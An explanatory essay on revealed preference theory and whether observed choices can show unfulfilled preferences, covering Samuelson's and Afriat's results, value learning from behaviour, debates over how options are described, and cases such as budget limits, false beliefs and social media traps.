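# Revealed preference and the problem of unfulfilled preferences

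## How choices are read as preferences

Revealed preference is a method of using people's choices to work out what they want. The economist Paul Samuelson introduced it in 1938 to study how shoppers respond to prices. If someone takes one option when another is available, an observer concludes that the person prefers the option they took. Economists have since applied the method far beyond shopping, and philosophers argue over what can be learned from it about a person's good. Researchers in artificial intelligence use related methods to infer people's goals from their behaviour.

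The method usually assumes that people are rational, meaning that they always choose the available option they most prefer. This is a problem for anyone trying to identify people whose preferences go unfulfilled, because on that assumption no choice can be evidence that the chooser missed a better available option. How serious the problem is depends on what "preference" and "unfulfilled" mean, and on how much an observer can infer from a record of choices.

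### Samuelson's method

Economists once explained choice by the pursuit of pleasure, and took preferring one thing to another to mean getting more pleasure from it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) recounts, Vilfredo Pareto objected early in the twentieth century that nobody could measure pleasure accurately, and he urged social scientists to make do with rankings that show which things are better but not by how much. But such a ranking was still something in a person's head. Samuelson proposed to "start anew" and define preference through choice, without mentioning mental states. Hands, in *The Road to Rationalization*, attributes each of these changes to economists' desire for a theory that rested on things they could observe. According to Econlib, Samuelson also had a more practical aim, which was to tell from a consumer's choices whether a change in prices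 had left that consumer better off.

The data are a list of purchases, each with the prices at the time. A bundle is the quantities that someone buys on one occasion. If a shopper buys bundle x when bundle y would have cost the same or less, economists say that x is directly revealed preferred to y. *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory* (Demuynck and Hjertstrand, 2019) gives the condition as p·x ≥ p·y, where p·x is the cost of x at prices p, found by multiplying each quantity by its price and adding the results. The idea also works without prices, for any menu, meaning the set of options available in one choice. X then counts as at least as good as Y if the person chose X from some menu that also contained Y.

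Revealed preference also extends through chains of choices. Suppose a shopper buys x when she could have bought y instead, and on another day buys y when she could have bought z. Then x is indirectly revealed preferred to z, even if x and z were never both options on the same day.

Choices reveal little about preferences unless they are consistent, so the theory needs a consistency condition. Samuelson's weak axiom requires that if x is directly revealed preferred to y, then y is never directly revealed preferred to x. A shopper can satisfy this axiom even if their revealed preferences form a cycle of three or more bundles. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker ruled out cycles of any length. The generalized axiom of revealed preference, which later economists mostly use, also rules out cycles but allows ties. It requires that if x is revealed preferred to y, directly or through a chain, then the shopper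 never buys y at prices at which x is strictly cheaper.

### Two shoppers

Suppose Rosa and Karl each buy apples and pears in the same two weeks. In the first week an apple costs 1 and a pear costs 2, so prices are (1, 2). In the second week they are (2, 1). With bundles written as (apples, pears), Rosa buys (2, 4) in the first week and (4, 2) in the second. Karl buys (4, 3) and then (3, 4).

| Bundle | Who bought it, and when | Cost at prices (1, 2) | Cost at prices (2, 1) |
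|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | Rosa, first week | 10 | 8 |
| (4, 2) | Rosa, second week | 8 | 10 |
| (4, 3) | Karl, first week | 10 | 11 |
| (3, 4) | Karl, second week | 11 | 10 |

Rosa spent 10 in the first week on (2, 4), when (4, 2) would have cost her 8. The remaining 2 would have bought two more apples, giving her (6, 2). If more fruit is better, (6, 2) ranks strictly above (4, 2). She chose (2, 4) when she could have had (6, 2), so (2, 4) must also rank strictly above (4, 2). By the same reasoning, her choice in the second week means that (4, 2) must rank strictly above (2, 4). No single ranking can satisfy both conditions, so Rosa's choices violate the generalized axiom and the weak axiom.

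Karl's purchases raise no such difficulty. When he bought (4, 3) for 10, the other bundle would have cost 11. A week later he bought the other bundle for 10, when (4, 3) would have cost 11. An observer can't infer from either purchase how he ranks the two bundles, because he never turned one down for the other.

Rosa's receipts do not show why her choices violated the axiom. Her tastes may have changed between the two weeks, or she may have made a mistake in one or both of them. The axiom assumes one fixed ranking throughout, so a violation means only that no fixed ranking of the assumed kind fits her choices.

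### Afriat's theorem

Karl passes the test, so a sensible set of preferences could explain his shopping. This follows from a theorem by Sydney Afriat (1967). Samuelson and Houthakker had assumed that the economist knows what a consumer would buy at every combination of prices and income, but Afriat took the more realistic case of a finite list of purchases. He proved that such a list satisfies the generalized axiom if and only if there is a utility function, a rule that assigns a number to every bundle, on which each purchase scores at least as high as anything else the shopper could have afforded. It is easy to see that the choices of anyone who maximizes a utility function that rises with quantity will never form a circle. The surprising part is that the absence of circles is enough to guarantee that such a function exists. *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles* (Dziewulski,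 Lanier and Quah, 2024) describes this absence as the only consequence that utility maximization has for a list of purchases.

The proof works by finding numbers. Give each purchase t a utility level uₜ and a positive number λₜ, which stands for what an extra unit of money was worth to the shopper at the time. The numbers have to satisfy, for every pair of purchases s and t,

uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ × (cost of bundle s at the prices of t − cost of bundle t at those prices).

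For Rosa, the cost difference is 8 − 10 = −2 in both comparisons. So u₂ would have to be lower than u₁ by at least 2λ₁, and u₁ lower than u₂ by at least 2λ₂, which is impossible. For Karl, the difference is 11 − 10 = 1 in both comparisons, and equal utility levels with both λs set to 1 satisfy the inequalities. Afriat's construction gives a utility function for him that is, up to a constant, the smaller of two sums: apples + 2 × pears, and 2 × apples + pears. In the first week, the first sum equals his spending, so no bundle he could afford has a value above 10, and (4, 3) has a value of exactly 10. The same reasoning applies to the second week, using the second sum.

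That function is one of many that fit both of Karl's purchases. Subtracting a half from the second sum gives another, under which he ranks (4, 3) above (3, 4) instead of being indifferent. Subtracting the half from the first sum instead reverses that ranking. So the theorem guarantees that some utility function would account for the purchases, but it doesn't identify which one, if any, is Karl's. The encyclopedia entry *Revealed Preference* calls the resulting preference an "as if" preference, which need not be the chooser's true one.

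Dziewulski and colleagues note that any list of purchases, including Rosa's, fits a person who is indifferent between all bundles, because no choice would be wrong for such a person. So that some purchases can fail the test, economists assume that close to every bundle there is another the shopper would like better. The earlier assumption that more fruit is better served this purpose. It is a mild assumption for fruit, but it is still about what people want, and economists have to make it before they look at any purchases.

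### What "preference" may mean

So far, "preference" has meant a summary of choices. Saying that Rosa prefers (2, 4) to (4, 2) describes a pattern in what she buys. In ordinary speech, the word more often means a state of mind, a comparative judgement that exists before the choice and helps cause it. Economists who ask whether a policy has made people better off often treat preference as a measure of what is good for a person. Samuelson was already close to this use when he sought to infer from a consumer's choices whether a price change had helped them.

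The same choice can be read as different preferences, depending on which meaning is used. Suppose Rosa wants a meal without fish and orders the soup instead of the salad because she wrongly believes the soup has no fish in it. If preference means what she chose, she prefers the soup. If it means her state of mind, she prefers a meal without fish, and she ordered the soup because of that preference and her false belief. Which dish was better for her depends on a theory of welfare, which neither her order nor her state of mind provides. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most economists never followed Samuelson in defining preference by choice, and that Samuelson himself may have changed his mind. Economists and philosophers still dispute which meaning is correct.

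Suppose further that Rosa enjoys the soup and never finds out. She feels satisfied, but her preference for a meal without fish is unfulfilled. In the sense used here, a preference is satisfied when what the person prefers is the case, whether or not they know it or feel anything about it. In *Two Ways to Satisfy (and No Way to Satisfy Utilitarians)*, Zinke defines a person's preference that p as satisfied if and only if p. A person can also get exactly what they wanted and not feel satisfied.

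A preference is unfulfilled when what the person prefers does not come about. Almost everyone has many such preferences. Karl, for example, would presumably have liked ten apples and ten pears, but they would have cost 30 at either week's prices, and he had only 10 to spend. The argument about revealed preference concerns only the unfulfilled preferences that a person could have fulfilled by choosing differently.

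### Adding preferences up, and teaching them to machines

Two projects depend heavily on distinguishing the satisfaction of a preference from the feeling of satisfaction. One is preference utilitarianism, the view that we should bring about the greatest total satisfaction of preferences. Hedonistic utilitarianism instead counts happiness or some other state of mind, so the distinction affects what each view adds up. A hedonist would count Rosa's soup as a success, while a preference utilitarian would count it as at least partly a failure.

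The bare definition leaves open whether to satisfy the preferences people already have or to change them. If Ann prefers an apple to a banana, one can give her the apple or bring her to prefer the banana she already has. Zinke points out that her resulting preference is satisfied either way, and doubts that a preference utilitarian can explain why existing preferences should come first without appealing to something else, such as autonomy. Samuelson's method also yields only a ranking for each person, without the amounts needed to add utilities together. One could double or square Karl's utility numbers without changing any purchase they predict.

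The other project is value learning, which means building a machine that infers what people want from their behaviour or judgements and acts on it. A common technique is inverse reinforcement learning, in which the machine observes what people do and looks for goals that would explain it. Engineers often prefer this to having the machine copy the behaviour, because copying is of little use when the machine has to outperform people or work in surroundings where nobody has shown it what to do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) states that these methods usually assume human behaviour is optimal, or optimal apart from random noise, which is a slightly looser form of the economists' rationality assumption.

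Armstrong and Mindermann also give exact terms for the gap between what people want and what they do. A policy is a full description of what an agent does in every situation, much as a complete demand function covers every combination of prices and income. A reward function represents the agent's preferences by assigning a number to each action in each situation. A planner is the rule that turns a reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's rationality and errors. Regret is the value the agent could have obtained minus the value it did obtain, both measured by its own reward function. Suppose Karl's policy is to order coffee at a counter that sells only tea and coffee. If his reward function gives tea 1 and coffee 0, his planner must be a poor one, such as always choosing the lower-valued drink, and his regret is 1 − 0 = 1. If his reward function instead gives coffee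 1 and tea 0, a planner that picks the higher-valued drink also has him order coffee, and his regret is 0.

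## Why a rational chooser seems to leave no preference unfulfilled

Karl's coffee order fits a regret of 1 and a regret of 0 equally well. An observer who assumes that he picked the better drink will conclude that his regret is 0, and would have concluded the same if he had ordered tea. In an essay on the difficulties of preference utilitarianism, the blogger niplav (2023) argues more generally that we can't find out which human preferences went unfulfilled unless we assume some irrationality, because we could always suppose that each person is perfectly fulfilling their own preferences at every moment.

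niplav gives this a single sentence. In steps, the argument is:

1. An observer learns what a person prefers only from what the person chooses.
2. The observer assumes that every choice is the option the person ranks highest, or joint highest, among those available.
3. A person could have done better by their own preferences only if some available option ranked above the one they took.
4. By step 2, no available option ever ranks above the one they took.
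5. So the observer will never find a preference that the person left unfulfilled and could have fulfilled by choosing differently.
6. To find one, the observer has to give up step 2 for at least some choices, and needs a model of error to say which.

Step 3 is about how the person ranks whole options. Someone who gets up early for a train gives up a lie-in that she wanted and could have had. But she ranked catching the train above the lie-in, so staying in bed would have left her worse off by her own ranking. Under this argument, missing the lie-in is therefore not a failure.

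Step 1 matters because the observer cannot check step 2 under it. If Karl could tell the observer that he prefers tea, and the observer believed him, his coffee order would be evidence of a mistake. But the observer has only the order, so they have to infer Karl's preference from the same choice they want to assess.

The conclusion is also limited to what an observer can find, so people may still often fail to get what they want. It does not cover preferences that go unfulfilled through poverty, bad luck or false belief.

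The same result follows from the definition of regret that Armstrong and Mindermann use, V*(R) − V(π, R), where V(π, R) is the expected value of policy π under reward function R and V*(R) is the highest expected value any policy could achieve. An optimal planner by definition turns each reward function R into a policy worth V*(R), so its regret is zero. This is true for any R, whether it rewards smoking or giving up smoking. An observer who assumes in advance that the planner is optimal has therefore also assumed that regret is zero, and watching people can only change which reward function the observer attributes to them.

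### One smoker, three readings

Leaving the planner unspecified changes the analysis considerably. Armstrong and Mindermann start from any policy and build three pairs of planner and reward function, each of which produces exactly that policy. They call the pairs degenerate, since nobody would propose them as a serious account of a person. The pairs are useful because they lead to such different assessments of the same behaviour.

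Ines, a hypothetical smoker, can smoke or refrain in each of two situations, a break at work and an evening at home with her children. She smokes on breaks and refrains at home, and what she does in one situation has no effect on the other.

Suppose first that whatever Ines does has a reward of 1 and whatever she doesn't do has a reward of 0. Her planner picks the action with the higher reward. She gets a total reward of 2 over one break and one evening, which is the most any policy could bring her, so all her preferences are satisfied.

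Now put a minus sign in front of every reward, and replace the planner with one that picks the action with the lowest reward. On a break, smoking is worth −1 and refraining 0, so she smokes. At home, refraining is worth −1 and smoking 0, so she refrains. The two reversals cancel out, which is why her behaviour stays the same. But she ends up with −2 when she could have had 0, and no policy could have done worse. All her preferences are frustrated. (A footnote in the paper gives the regret here as −1 at each step, but by the paper's own definition it is 0 − (−1) = 1.)

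In the final case, every reward is 0, and Ines has a planner that makes her smoke on breaks and refrain at home whatever the rewards are. In this case, she has no preferences for her behaviour to satisfy or frustrate.

| Reading of Ines | Rewards on a break (smoke, refrain) | Rewards at home (smoke, refrain) | Planner | Value obtained | Best possible value | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
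| All preferences satisfied | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | picks the higher reward | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| All preferences frustrated | −1, 0 | 0, −1 | picks the lower reward | −2 | 0 | 2 |
| No preferences | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | ignores rewards | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Watching Ines for longer wouldn't help, because all three readings make the same predictions. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows her complete policy and so can predict everything she will do. Regret doesn't fully separate the readings either, because it is 0 both if Ines has everything she wants and if she wants nothing.

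Ines's sister would probably reject all three readings. She might say that Ines wants to give up smoking altogether and gives in when she is on a break. That reading has a reward of 1 for refraining and 0 for smoking in both situations, and a planner that goes wrong at work. Ines gets 1 out of a possible 2, so her regret is 1. This reading also fits her behaviour, since any reward function fits when paired with some planner. It is the only one of the four that gives her the sort of unfulfilled preference most people would recognise. But her sister didn't infer it from Ines's smoking alone. She may have heard Ines talk about quitting, or know something about nicotine.

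The reading on which Ines always picks what she likes least is silly, but we think so because of what we already believe about people. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that assuming rational behaviour is often a good enough approximation. They object that economists can take it too far, because a person who misses a goal they could have reached may not have wanted to miss it.

### Three strengths of the rationality assumption

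Rosa's fruit purchases seem to be a counterexample to niplav's argument. They violated the generalized axiom, so no fixed ranking of the assumed kind makes both of them the best she could do. An observer can still suppose that she was perfectly fulfilling her preferences, but how depends on which of at least three possible assumptions the observer makes.

The weakest assumption is that, on each occasion, the person chooses what they rank highest on that occasion. Any single choice fits this, because the observer can always put the chosen option at the top of the ranking. Any series of choices also fits if the ranking may change from one choice to the next. Rosa preferred (2, 4) in the first week and (4, 2) in the second, and she got what she wanted both times. niplav's wording, "at each moment", requires only this assumption.

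A more demanding assumption is that the person has one fixed ranking and chooses by it from every menu. Observed choices can refute this assumption, and Rosa's receipts do, provided she prefers more fruit to less. Whichever way a fixed ranking orders her two bundles, in at least one week she passed up something that ranked above what she bought.

Choices can show that someone missed a better option, if the observer is justified in assuming a fixed ranking. This is a limited exception to niplav's claim. The observer can't tell from the receipts which week's choice was the mistake, and many mistakes are consistent. If Karl always orders the drink he likes less, his orders will never form a cycle, so no consistency test will detect his mistake.

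The third assumption keeps the fixed ranking but lets the observer describe the options as finely as they like. Apples in the first week and apples in the second week can then count as different goods, perhaps because the weather changed. On this description, Rosa never faced the same bundle twice, so her two purchases can't conflict.

The trick works for any list of choices. If we label every option with the date and the menu it came from, no labelled option appears on more than one menu. We can then give a value of 1 to each option the person took and 0 to each one they turned down, so that every choice is the highest-valued option on its menu. The satisfied reading of Ines worked this way. Her rewards depended on the situation as well as the action, so smoking on a break and smoking at home were already two different things she could want.

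No choice by anyone, at any time, could contradict this third assumption, so it cannot be used to predict how people will behave. It is also nearly equivalent to letting the ranking change with every choice, since it makes little difference whether we say that Rosa's tastes differ from one date to another or that apples on different dates are different goods.

### How finely to describe an option

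It is hard to keep the useful middle assumption just by banning fanciful descriptions, because some fine-grained descriptions are plainly right. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, takes an example from the economist Amartya Sen. A friend offers you a choice of two desserts and will eat the other one herself. You take a big apple over an orange, and an orange over a small apple. Offered the big apple and the small one, you politely take the small one. Your choices go round in a circle, yet nobody who knows about table manners would think you had made a mistake. Taking the big apple and leaving your friend the small one is a different act from taking the big apple and leaving her the orange. Once the options are described that way, your choices no longer form a circle.

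In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), Sen argued that nobody can tell whether a set of choices is consistent without referring to something outside the choices, such as the person's objectives, values or norms. In *Is the idea of purely internal consistency of choice bizarre?* (1995), he answered yes, but granted that there are still practical reasons to use consistency conditions. If Sen is right, even the verdict on Rosa rested on outside information, because the observer had to know that a pear is the same thing to her whichever week she buys it in.

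The philosopher John Broome raised a related problem in *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993). A Humean, in his sense, believes that no preference is irrational by itself. David Hume's example was preferring the destruction of the world to the scratching of one's finger. A moderate Humean adds, as an extreme Humean does not, that some combinations of preferences are irrational, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Most decision theory fits the moderate position, and so does revealed preference theory when economists use it to test for such cycles without judging what people want.

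Broome's example, as Mamou reconstructs it, is a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather stay at home than go to Rome, and rather go to Rome than go mountaineering. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay at home. That is a cycle. Maurice replies that he has four options in mind, not three. Staying at home when the alternative was mountaineering would make him look like a coward, and staying at home when the alternative was Rome would not. From best to worst, his ranking is:

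home (instead of Rome), Rome, mountaineering, home (instead of mountaineering).

There is no cycle in this ranking, and it explains all three of his choices.

Before saying whether Maurice is rational, Broome points out that if Maurice may split his options whenever he likes, then anyone may, and the ban on cycles forbids nothing. He sees two ways to stop this. The first is to count two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. The second is to count them as different but require people to be indifferent between them unless the difference justifies a preference. Both rules imply that some preferences are irrational by themselves, which Humeans deny. Broome concludes that the moderate Humean position is unstable, because its supporters must either become extreme Humeans, who allow any pattern of choices, or give up being Humeans.

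Philosophers have tried to defend the moderate view by looking more closely at what Maurice cares about. Mamou reports a proposal by Dreier, who would ask Maurice whether he prefers "staying at home instead of going to Rome" to "going mountaineering". Maurice's cycle is rational if he does, and irrational if he hadn't noticed it, or noticed and didn't care how the alternatives bear on each other. No one could run this test by watching Maurice choose, because he can stay at home instead of going to Rome only when Rome is the other option, so he can never be offered a choice between that and mountaineering.

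Mamou doubts that the test picks out the right people, and invents Mauricette to show why. Mauricette makes the same three choices as Maurice, but for a different reason: going to Rome when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick. In her case, Rome is the option that needs to be split in two. Nothing in her story suggests that she would pass Dreier's test, yet her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's. Mamou thinks Broome's argument doesn't defeat the moderate Humean. Decision theory assumes that a description of the options already contains everything that matters to the person. It provides no way to judge whether the description is a good one, so that requires some other theory.

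Whether Broome or Mamou is right about Humeans makes little difference to someone who observes only choices. Maurice, Mauricette and a careless third person could all make the same three choices. Maurice and Mauricette would have got what they wanted each time, but the careless person would have missed a better option at least once. To tell them apart, the observer needs to know which differences between options matter to each of them, which can't be determined from the choices.

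### Marbles, bottle caps and livers

The interpretation on which Ines is satisfied doesn't depend on her being a person. It requires only a list of situations and what she does in each. One can write the same kind of list for a marble in a bowl and assign a reward to whatever the marble does. niplav also notes that, on a purely behavioural view, every physical system has preferences, and a system in equilibrium seems to have achieved them. niplav calls this clearly nonsensical.

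The part about equilibrium needs an extra assumption. A marble at rest at the bottom of the bowl seems satisfied because we read its behaviour as a preference for being low down. If the marble is rewarded for whatever it does, it is just as satisfied while rolling. If the signs are reversed, as in the frustrated reading of Ines, it lies at the bottom with every preference unfulfilled. The marble's behaviour gives no reason to favour any of these descriptions.

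A stricter behavioural test might avoid attributing preferences to marbles. niplav points to Filan's *Bottle caps aren't optimisers*, which examines such a test for optimization. On the definition Filan criticises, a system optimizes for a goal to the extent that the goal is achieved much better than it would be if the system didn't exist or behaved randomly. A cap on a bottle of water passes because the water would probably evaporate or spill without it. Yet the cap is a rigid object, and its designer was the one who wanted the water to stay in. Optimization is not quite the same as having preferences, but the same difficulty applies to both.

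Filan admits that the bottle cap isn't a very compelling counterexample, because requiring an optimizer to be hard to describe in any simpler way would exclude it. His other example is his liver, which is complicated. If it stopped working, he would die and his bank balance would suffer. Given how the rest of his body works, it is hard to think of anything his liver could do that would make him much richer. The test therefore counts his liver as optimizing his bank balance. Later, in *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization*, he argued that the test also excludes some systems that really are optimizers.

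One reader of Filan's post proposed a better behavioural test: how well a system reaches its goal when circumstances change or someone gets in the way. An ordinary bottle cap stays on its bottle only in a narrow range of circumstances, while a superintelligent cap that aimed to stay on would manage it even if people tried to remove it. This test separates people from bottle caps, at least roughly. It doesn't help with Ines, because her policy already covers every situation she could face and all three readings still fit it.

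Filan thinks the answer lies in how the system works internally. He counts gradient ascent, a procedure for finding higher values of some quantity, as optimization because he can see that each step raises the quantity a little. He would like a definition that one could check by examining how a system works, without running it. In a later review of his post, he wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had produced one.

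An observer can apply revealed preference only to people, or only to things that resemble agents. niplav notes that evolution might resemble an agent closely enough to qualify, and doubts that we owe it large amounts of copied DNA. Limiting the method to people avoids that problem, but the observer must still decide whether Ines smokes on her breaks because she wants to.

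## Which unfulfilled preferences remain without assuming irrationality

Ines's case is hard to judge because she could have refrained from smoking on her breaks. Many other people chose as well as they could and still don't have what they want. An observer can find some of them even while assuming that nobody ever makes a mistake, so niplav's claim is too broad.

### Too little money

In the first week, Karl spent his 10 on four apples and three pears, or (4, 3). Suppose he later has 30 to spend at the same prices and buys (10, 10), when he could have bought (4, 3) again. Then (10, 10) is revealed preferred to (4, 3). If his tastes haven't changed, he also preferred (10, 10) in the first week but couldn't afford it. The observer has found an unfulfilled preference while assuming that Karl always bought the best he could afford.

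The inference depends on Karl's ranking staying fixed, as discussed earlier. If his ranking can change with every choice, what he buys when richer is not evidence of what he wanted when poorer.

### Bad luck and false beliefs

Suppose a woman pays 10 for a ticket that returns 30 if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. The ticket returns 15 on average, so it is a good bet for someone who can spare the money. The coin lands tails. Her other choices show that she prefers more money to less, so she would rather have kept her 10, and that preference is unfulfilled. But her regret in Armstrong and Mindermann's sense is zero, because they measure regret by expected value and she made the best choice open to her before the coin landed.

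People also go without things because they are misinformed. The philosopher Daniel Hausman's *Preference, Value, Choice, and Welfare* (2012) criticises attempts to define preferences by choices. One of its examples is Romeo, who kills himself because he believes Juliet is dead. Juliet is alive, so Romeo could have lived with her. An observer who knew his options but not his beliefs would conclude that he preferred death to life with Juliet. He actually preferred death to life without her. His preference for a life with Juliet went unfulfilled because of his false belief.

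Hausman (2023) points out in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* that someone who prefers x may still choose y from a menu containing both, because they wrongly think x is unavailable. On his account of how economists explain choice, people choose the option they rank highest among those they think are available, so nobody can infer preferences from choices without knowing something about beliefs.

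The rationality assumption therefore needs rewording. It should require that people choose what they rank highest given what they know. If it required them to take the best option really available, Romeo would be irrational simply for not knowing that Juliet was alive. Under the reworded assumption, Romeo can be rational, and so can Rosa, who ordered the soup because she thought it had no fish in it. An observer could test this by telling Rosa what is in the soup and seeing whether she changes her order. If she does, the observer has found her unfulfilled preference without assuming that she reasons badly.

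Some false beliefs are the believer's own fault. A gambler who has just seen three heads may bet on tails because he thinks tails is due. He has the same information as everyone else but draws the wrong conclusion from it, so his losses do involve an error. *Choices, situations, and happiness* (Kőszegi and Rabin, 2008) shows how an observer could infer such a belief from the bets a person accepts.

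### Other people's choices

In many situations, what happens to a person depends partly on what others do, so the person never gets to choose between the possible outcomes. Hausman argues from this that preferences are not just choices. If they were, a player would have no preferences among the outcomes that another player settles, but game theory requires players to have such preferences.

Social media may be an example. A student can decide whether to use TikTok, but not whether everyone else does. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) surveyed more than 1,000 US college students in the summer of 2023 to find out what they would choose if they could decide both. They asked TikTok and Instagram users what it would take for them to deactivate their accounts for four weeks.

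The researchers asked each student user about three situations. In the first, the student would deactivate their account while everyone else carried on using theirs. In the second, the researchers would also ask all the other participating students at the university to deactivate in return for money. In the third, the student would decide for everyone, either leaving things as they were or deactivating the accounts of all participating students, including their own. In this third situation, students could ask for payment or give up a payment to have the accounts deactivated.

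Students had a reason to answer truthfully. A computer would draw an amount of money, and a student selected for the study would receive that amount if they had said they would accept less. Overstating their price could lose them a deal they would have liked and could not raise their payment. The averages were as follows.

| Situation | TikTok users | Instagram users |
|---|---|---|
| Deactivating alone | demanded $55 | demanded $47 |
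| Deactivating when others had also been asked to | demanded $39 | demanded $37 |
| Deactivating all participating students' accounts | offered $24 | offered $6 |

The average user wanted a good deal of money to quit alone, but would have paid for everyone to quit together. Users disagreed a lot, however. Sixty percent of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would have paid to switch off everyone's accounts, while the median Instagram user valued the platform's existence at $10.

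The paper models this with two quantities. A student's utility is u(1, X) if she uses the platform and u(0, X) if she doesn't, where X is the fraction of other people who use it. Her utility when nobody uses it, u(0, 0), is set at zero. Since the platforms are free, she is in a trap if

u(1, X) > u(0, X) and u(1, X) < 0.

A student whose answers match the TikTok averages would pay 24 to have everyone off the platform, so u(1, X) is −24. If she left by herself, she would be worse off by another 55, so u(0, X) is −79. Using TikTok is the better of her two options, but she would still rather nobody used it. Bursztyn and colleagues point out that people can end up in such a trap even with perfectly rational expectations and no self-control problems.

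*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later summary of the work, reports why people kept using a platform they wished did not exist. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 40% of these users on TikTok and 76% on Instagram. The researchers also ran the experiment with navigation apps, to check whether students simply disliked technology companies or other people's phone habits. Students placed a positive value on the existence of navigation apps, and only 5% said they would prefer a world without them.

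The evidence that some students are trapped is better than the evidence on how many are. Only 57% of the TikTok users and 46% of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused may like the platforms more. The mass deactivation never took place, because the researchers couldn't recruit the required two-thirds of students at any university. Participants in the Instagram and navigation surveys had put the chance of reaching that number at about 45%, so many of them were answering about something they didn't expect to happen. When asked directly, 33% of TikTok users said they would prefer to live in a world without TikTok. That is still a large share, but it is far lower than the 60% who would have paid to switch it off on campus.

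### Bad options and shrunken wants

Choosing an option doesn't always mean wanting it. *Revealed desirability* (Barokas, 2022) extends a model by the economist Gerasimou in which each person has a ranking of options and a set of options they find desirable. Any option ranked above a desirable one is also desirable. A person who has to take something takes the highest-ranked option, but a person who is free to refuse everything takes it only if it is desirable.

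In Barokas's example, Alice is out for a walk and looking for dinner. Only McDonald's is open, and she decides not to eat there, which shows that she finds McDonald's undesirable. If she instead drives half an hour to a restaurant, passing several others on the way, that shows she finds it desirable. But if a lockdown keeps her at home with a few things to eat, an observer can't conclude that she finds the one she picks desirable.

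Suppose Alice picks a meal in lockdown that she has turned down when she was free to refuse it. She is eating something she doesn't want, so her preference for a desirable dinner is unfulfilled, even though she chose the best meal available. The observer can infer this from her choices without assuming that she made a mistake. Her choices could also contradict the model, which implies that if she ever takes an option when she could have refused everything, she never rejects every option on a menu that includes it.

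A difficulty with this approach is that how good an option refusing is depends on the circumstances. Alice presumably had something to eat at home when she walked past McDonald's. If she had been starving, she might have gone in, and an observer using the model would have called McDonald's desirable. Similarly, a worker who would go hungry without a dangerous job is free to refuse it only in the sense that a starving Alice would be free to walk past McDonald's. When refusing has such bad consequences, accepting a job is poor evidence that someone wants it.

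Alice in lockdown still wants a better dinner, but people who go without something for long enough may stop wanting it. The philosopher Jon Elster called such preferences adaptive, and in *Sour Grapes* (1983) he compared them to those of the fox in the fable, who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour. Sen, who was more concerned with poverty, argued that people deprived for a long time may come to want only what they can realistically get, so that counting fulfilled desires makes their lives seem better than they are.

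An observer could test whether the fox has an unfulfilled preference for grapes by putting them within his reach. If he eats them, he probably wanted them all along and was consoling himself. If he leaves them, he has stopped wanting them, though his earlier jumping is evidence that he used to. So when a preference has fully adapted, the rationality assumption doesn't hide an unfulfilled one, because the person no longer has the old preference. They may still be badly off, but one can't establish this by checking whether they have what they now prefer.

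### Death and cake

In several of these cases, the observer used a choice from one menu to judge how someone fared with a different menu. The observer used Karl's purchases when he had 30 to spend to judge the week when he had 10, and Alice's walk past McDonald's to judge her lockdown dinner. Kőszegi and Rabin argue that even a complete record of perfectly rational choices doesn't justify this inference.

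A person facing a menu X chooses the option c(X). Her well-being when she chooses x from X is h(x|X), so her actual well-being when she faces X is H(X) = h(c(X)|X). She is rational if c(X) is the option in X with the highest h(x|X). This condition compares only options on the same menu, so it doesn't restrict how h(x|X) relates to h(x|Y), her well-being from choosing the same option from a different menu Y.

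Their extreme example is a person who can face an early and painful death, either as her only option or with cake as an alternative. To put illustrative numbers on it, suppose

h(death|{death}) = 3, h(cake|{cake, death}) = 2, h(death|{cake, death}) = 1.

She chooses cake whenever she can, like anyone else, but she is best off when death is unavoidable. Letting her choose between the menus {death} and {cake, death} wouldn't help. She would pick the one with cake, because being able to choose between the menus already gives her a way to avoid death, and she would like to have no way to avoid it. The same problem arises if she chooses between menus of menus, or through any more complicated procedure.

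More generally, any behaviour, combined with any claim about which menus are better for a person, is consistent with full rationality. To prove this, we can take any record of choices and give each menu any value. If menu X has a value of 7, we set h at 7 for the option she chose from X and at 6 for every other option on it. We do the same for the other menus, using their own values. She then makes the best choice on every menu, and each menu is exactly as good for her as we assumed. Kőszegi and Rabin call their theorem trivial once stated.

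Common sense is enough to dismiss the idea that someone would be happiest with no escape from death, but it helps less with someone who always shares when she can. She may enjoy sharing, or she may share only to avoid guilt and wish that nobody had given her the chance. She would make the same choices either way. Sen's criticism of revealed preference raises a similar difficulty, which *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2011) sets out formally. If people act on moral principles as well as self-interest, the same choice can come from several combinations of the two.

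Kőszegi and Rabin also discuss experiments in which most people choose $11 for themselves and $25 for a stranger over $10 each. Perhaps they mind coming out behind but would feel even worse about costing a stranger $15 to prevent it. They would then be happier if someone gave them both $10 without asking them to choose. In a survey that Kőszegi and Rabin cite, people said they would be less satisfied with a settlement that gave the other side more, even when their own share stayed the same.

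### Menu independence

Economists usually avoid these conclusions by assuming menu independence, which means that how good an outcome is for a person does not depend on the other options available. In symbols, h(x|X) = h(x|Y) whenever x is on both menus. Death and cake then each have a single value for the person in the example. Since she chooses cake over death, she must be better off with the menu that has cake on it.

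The inferences about Karl and Alice need the same assumption. Without it, Karl might have been happy with (4, 3) when it was the best he could afford, and less happy with (10, 10) when he was richer and worried about what else he could buy. The evidence from the social media experiment also depends on this assumption. A student who would pay to switch off everyone's TikTok is choosing from a menu that includes keeping it. She might feel differently if her university banned TikTok without asking her.

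Choices can count against menu independence. The polite guest's choices in Sen's dessert example formed a cycle. If each fruit had the same value for her whatever else was on offer, she couldn't have chosen the best one every time. So either she made a mistake or menu independence is false in her case. Given what we know about table manners, she probably didn't make a mistake.

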